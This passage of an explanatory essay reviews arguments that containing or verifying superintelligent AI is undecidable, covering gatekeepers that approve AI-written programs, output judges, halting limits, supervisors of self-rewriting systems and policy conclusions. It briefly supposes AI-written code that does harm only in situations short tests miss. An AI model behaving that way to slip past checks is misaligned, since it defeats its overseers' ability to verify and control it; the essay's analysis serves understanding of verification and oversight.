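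Alfonseca and colleagues convey the difficulty of the harming problem by comparing it with the Busy Beaver problem. They mention about 40 five-state machines that nobody had yet proved to run forever, and suggest that a superintelligent machine must be harder to inspect because it has vastly more states. The Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines in 2024. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a machine is to verify. The verified compiler CompCert is enormously larger than any five-state machine, but its developers could prove that it works because they wrote it with the proof in mind.

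They also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The theorem does rule out a test that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is superintelligent. But people usually recognise ability by watching what someone does, and a program that solves one famous open problem after another has shown its ability. Observation can't confirm that a program *lacks* an ability, because the program may not have used it yet. This is a problem for anyone trying to confirm that a program has no dangerous abilities.

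### One program instead of all programs

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which objects that a developer needs to verify only one particular program. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet we can prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

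CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence may run any program on any input. Engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs but still surpasses people at every task they normally face. Alfonseca and colleagues quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate and their choices follow some logic.

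The objection about particular programs is correct, so the theorem does not show that safe superintelligence is impossible. CSER goes a little too far in adding that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra to be hard. It is a six-state Turing machine that turned up in a complete list of small machines, and nobody has yet settled whether it halts. Programs like this seem to be rare among those that people write for a purpose.

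The reply also leaves three difficulties. One is that many AI systems now routinely write and run programs. If a system may run whatever it writes, verifying its behaviour means verifying an unlimited number of new programs. A developer could forbid systems from writing and running programs, as CSER suggests, but would lose one of their most useful abilities.

Engineers can often avoid having to predict what a program will do by limiting what it can do. The seL4 kernel, for example, stops programs from reading memory without permission, no matter what those programs do, provided the hardware behaves as the kernel's proof assumes. Such a guarantee covers only the dangers that someone thought to specify.

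Another difficulty is that nobody can define harm formally. In the reduction, harm is one labelled operation in a programming language, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has already written perfectly reliable control strategies as a program. In practice, the same bank transfer may be a wage or a fraud, and the same message may comfort one reader and mislead another. Whether an action does harm depends on facts about people that no program receives in full. A verifier can't check a property that nobody has written down, even if the property would be decidable.

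The last difficulty is that an AI system may be too complicated to predict in practice, which CSER accepts and calls a great potential source of risk. A large language model contains billions of numbers set by training, and its developers didn't choose them to make a proof possible. The developers have a particular program, as CSER's objection requires, but no full specification of what it should do and no proof that it does it.

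### Rules that a gatekeeper can check

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from each program's text whether it may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for programs it allows and one for programs it forbids, and must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks for which rules the two rulebooks could cover every program.

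| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a certain forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about T steps to check |

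The first row has the same asymmetry as the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. For the rule about secrets, observation can confirm neither compliance nor a violation, because two reports that agree so far may differ later, and a report that is shorter than the other may only be slower. Under the third rule, a request that will never be answered looks the same as one with a long wait.

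Pérez-Acle also shows that for any rulebook of n bits that never approves a forbidden program, there is a harmless program of about n bits that it can't approve. A longer rulebook covers more programs but still leaves out a harmless one of about its own length.

These results are about the worst case. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of those that performed it, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But for any fixed number of steps, longer programs can perform the forbidden action after the test ends. Random programs are also a poor model of code written by a capable AI, which might do something harmful only in circumstances that a short test doesn't produce.

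A gatekeeper can do its job without classifying every program. Pérez-Acle shows that it only needs a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Linux has such a gatekeeper for small programs that extend its kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones. Simple lists can leave out many safe programs. In tests on all tiny machines with a fixed number of states, a list of machines that didn't contain the forbidden action covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

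Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something that a program visibly does. If the rule is "Publish a signed statement before acting", evidence can confirm that the program followed it, and nothing the program does later can undo that. This is useful for record-keeping, but the most important safety rules are prohibitions, and we can't turn "never do this" into a requirement to do something. For prohibitions, he suggests either accepting that the gatekeeper will refuse some harmless programs, or watching programs while they run and blocking the forbidden action when they attempt it. He also notes that his forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm, so somebody still has to decide what to forbid.

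### Systems that must halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology accept that alignment (whether an AI does what its designers intend) is undecidable for arbitrary systems. They therefore want developers to build systems that are easier to check. They assume a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and reports whether the output is acceptable. They propose starting with components proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that preserve this property. They also require every system to halt.

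A typical neural network meets the halting requirement by itself because it computes each output in a fixed number of arithmetic steps. A language model, however, runs in a loop, producing text one token at a time until it produces an end marker, and it might never produce one. Developers already prevent this by stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own limit.

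If the AI always halts, we can run the judge on each output before releasing it and substitute a harmless default for any output the judge rejects. Every released output is then acceptable to the judge, and we don't have to predict anything. But a series of outputs can cause harm even if each one is acceptable by itself, and a judge that checks them one at a time would miss it. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about one output doesn't carry over to an agent that runs in a loop. They also regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

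In the preprint of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues write that making halting decidable also makes a system's other properties decidable. This isn't true in general, because Rice showed that questions about all of a program's inputs stay undecidable even for programs that always stop. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming inputs of a fixed length, which makes the number of possible inputs finite.

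A finite number of inputs can still be far too many to check. A message of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 10^2408 possible values. Melo and colleagues recognise this and suggest a bound on running time closer to 2^80 steps than to the far larger number that a real computer's memory would allow. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would take two weeks to count to 2^80. A system that small would be much less capable than a modern language model, whose inputs can be longer than a book.

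Despite the title of their 2025 paper, Melo and colleagues state that halting only makes the question of alignment decidable and doesn't guarantee alignment. A system can also do serious damage before it halts. The main benefit of a time limit may simply be that it restricts how long a system can act before somebody looks at what it has done.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. He agrees that a program can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, by checking every case. But he wants a guarantee that covers every finite system the AI might become, and he argues that Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules this out.

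Trakhtenbrot showed that no program can confirm every statement of first-order logic that is true in all finite structures. For any Turing machine, we can write a formula that describes a run that halts. The formula is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when the machine runs forever. A program that could confirm all such truths could therefore confirm, for every machine that runs forever, that it does so, and no program can do that.

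A developer who wants to verify one system doesn't need a method that works for all such statements. Gumbau Mezquita asks for more because a general AI may rewrite itself. He considers an update rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that, under certain conditions, no program can tell for every starting program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

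The theorem is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a system is safe if it answers every question with a number below 100. Each update adds 1 to any answer below 49, changes 49 to 0, and adds 100 to any answer of 50 or more. The update makes some safe systems unsafe, such as one that always answers 60, and no program can tell in every case whether a system will stay safe after it.

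Suppose a system always answers 0, and each update raises its answer by 1 until it reaches 49, after which the next update returns it to 0. Its behaviour changes at every update, forever. But the first version's answers are below 50, and if a version's answers are below 50, so are the next version's, so every version is safe. This short proof covers the whole infinite sequence, using the method engineers use to verify loops. To verify a real AI that rewrites itself this way, someone would have to find a similar property, which could be extremely hard, but the theorem doesn't show that none exists.

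Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. In his view, a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. He overlooks that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. The programs that accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis are far simpler than Claude, and no mathematician had to trust Claude to trust the proof. A simple checker could also check a proof about an AI's program, if an AI or a person could write that proof.

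His argument is stronger where no such proof exists and the supervisor has only tests. He shows that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and misbehaves elsewhere, so test results are not a guarantee. But he is wrong to claim that any verifier that finishes in finite time must be limited in this way. A ranking function, for example, covers infinitely many starting values in one short proof.

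### What the arguments support in policy

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that undecidability makes perfect alignment mathematically impossible. They therefore recommend accepting some misalignment and encouraging many AI agents with different aims, so that the agents keep one another in check and none becomes dominant. They also want organisations to avoid depending on a single way of aligning AI.

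Neither step follows from undecidability. The theorems show that no method can tell, for every system, whether it is aligned, but this doesn't make any particular system misaligned. The theorems also apply to a group of AI agents as much as to a single one. Variety among AI systems may still be a good idea, as it is among crops or suppliers, but the case for it has to come from evidence about how groups of agents behave.

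Others might use the theorems to argue that nobody should build a superintelligence, because nobody could verify it. That argument needs a premise about the particular system developers would build, which the theorems don't provide. Undecidability applies equally to spreadsheets and aircraft software, so it gives a government no reason to treat a superintelligence differently. The better reasons are practical: developers can't define harm precisely, don't fully understand the systems they train, and have no proof of how those systems will behave in new situations.

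For a trained AI system acting in the world, the argument depends mostly on practical difficulty and little on the theorem. If the theorem were false and someone had a perfect halting decider, they could determine whether an AI would ever take a particular listed action in a simulated world. They would still need a complete list of harmful actions and an accurate simulation of people and societies, and nobody knows how to produce either.

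The distinction matters because practical difficulties can change. Research might make AI systems easier to understand, and developers might choose designs that are easier to verify, so CSER's reply supports funding both. It doesn't support confidence in current systems. Safety proofs exist for some programs, but that is no evidence that one exists for a given language model, or that anyone will find it in time to be useful.

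The theorem does matter for automatically approving software from unknown or untrusted authors, including programs that AI agents write. No gatekeeper could comply with a law that required it to approve every harmless program and refuse every harmful one. Legislators would have to choose which kind of mistake to allow, and for dangerous uses they could require the gatekeeper to refuse any program it can't show to be harmless.

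A checker could also require an AI's developer to supply a proof of its behaviour. RBC-Ukraine reported that no AI could ever fully check another AI and guarantee its behaviour. That is true of a checker that must work for every AI without help, but it needn't be true of one that is given a proof. The burden would fall on developers whose systems are safe but who can't prove it, and at present that could include every developer of a safe large language model.
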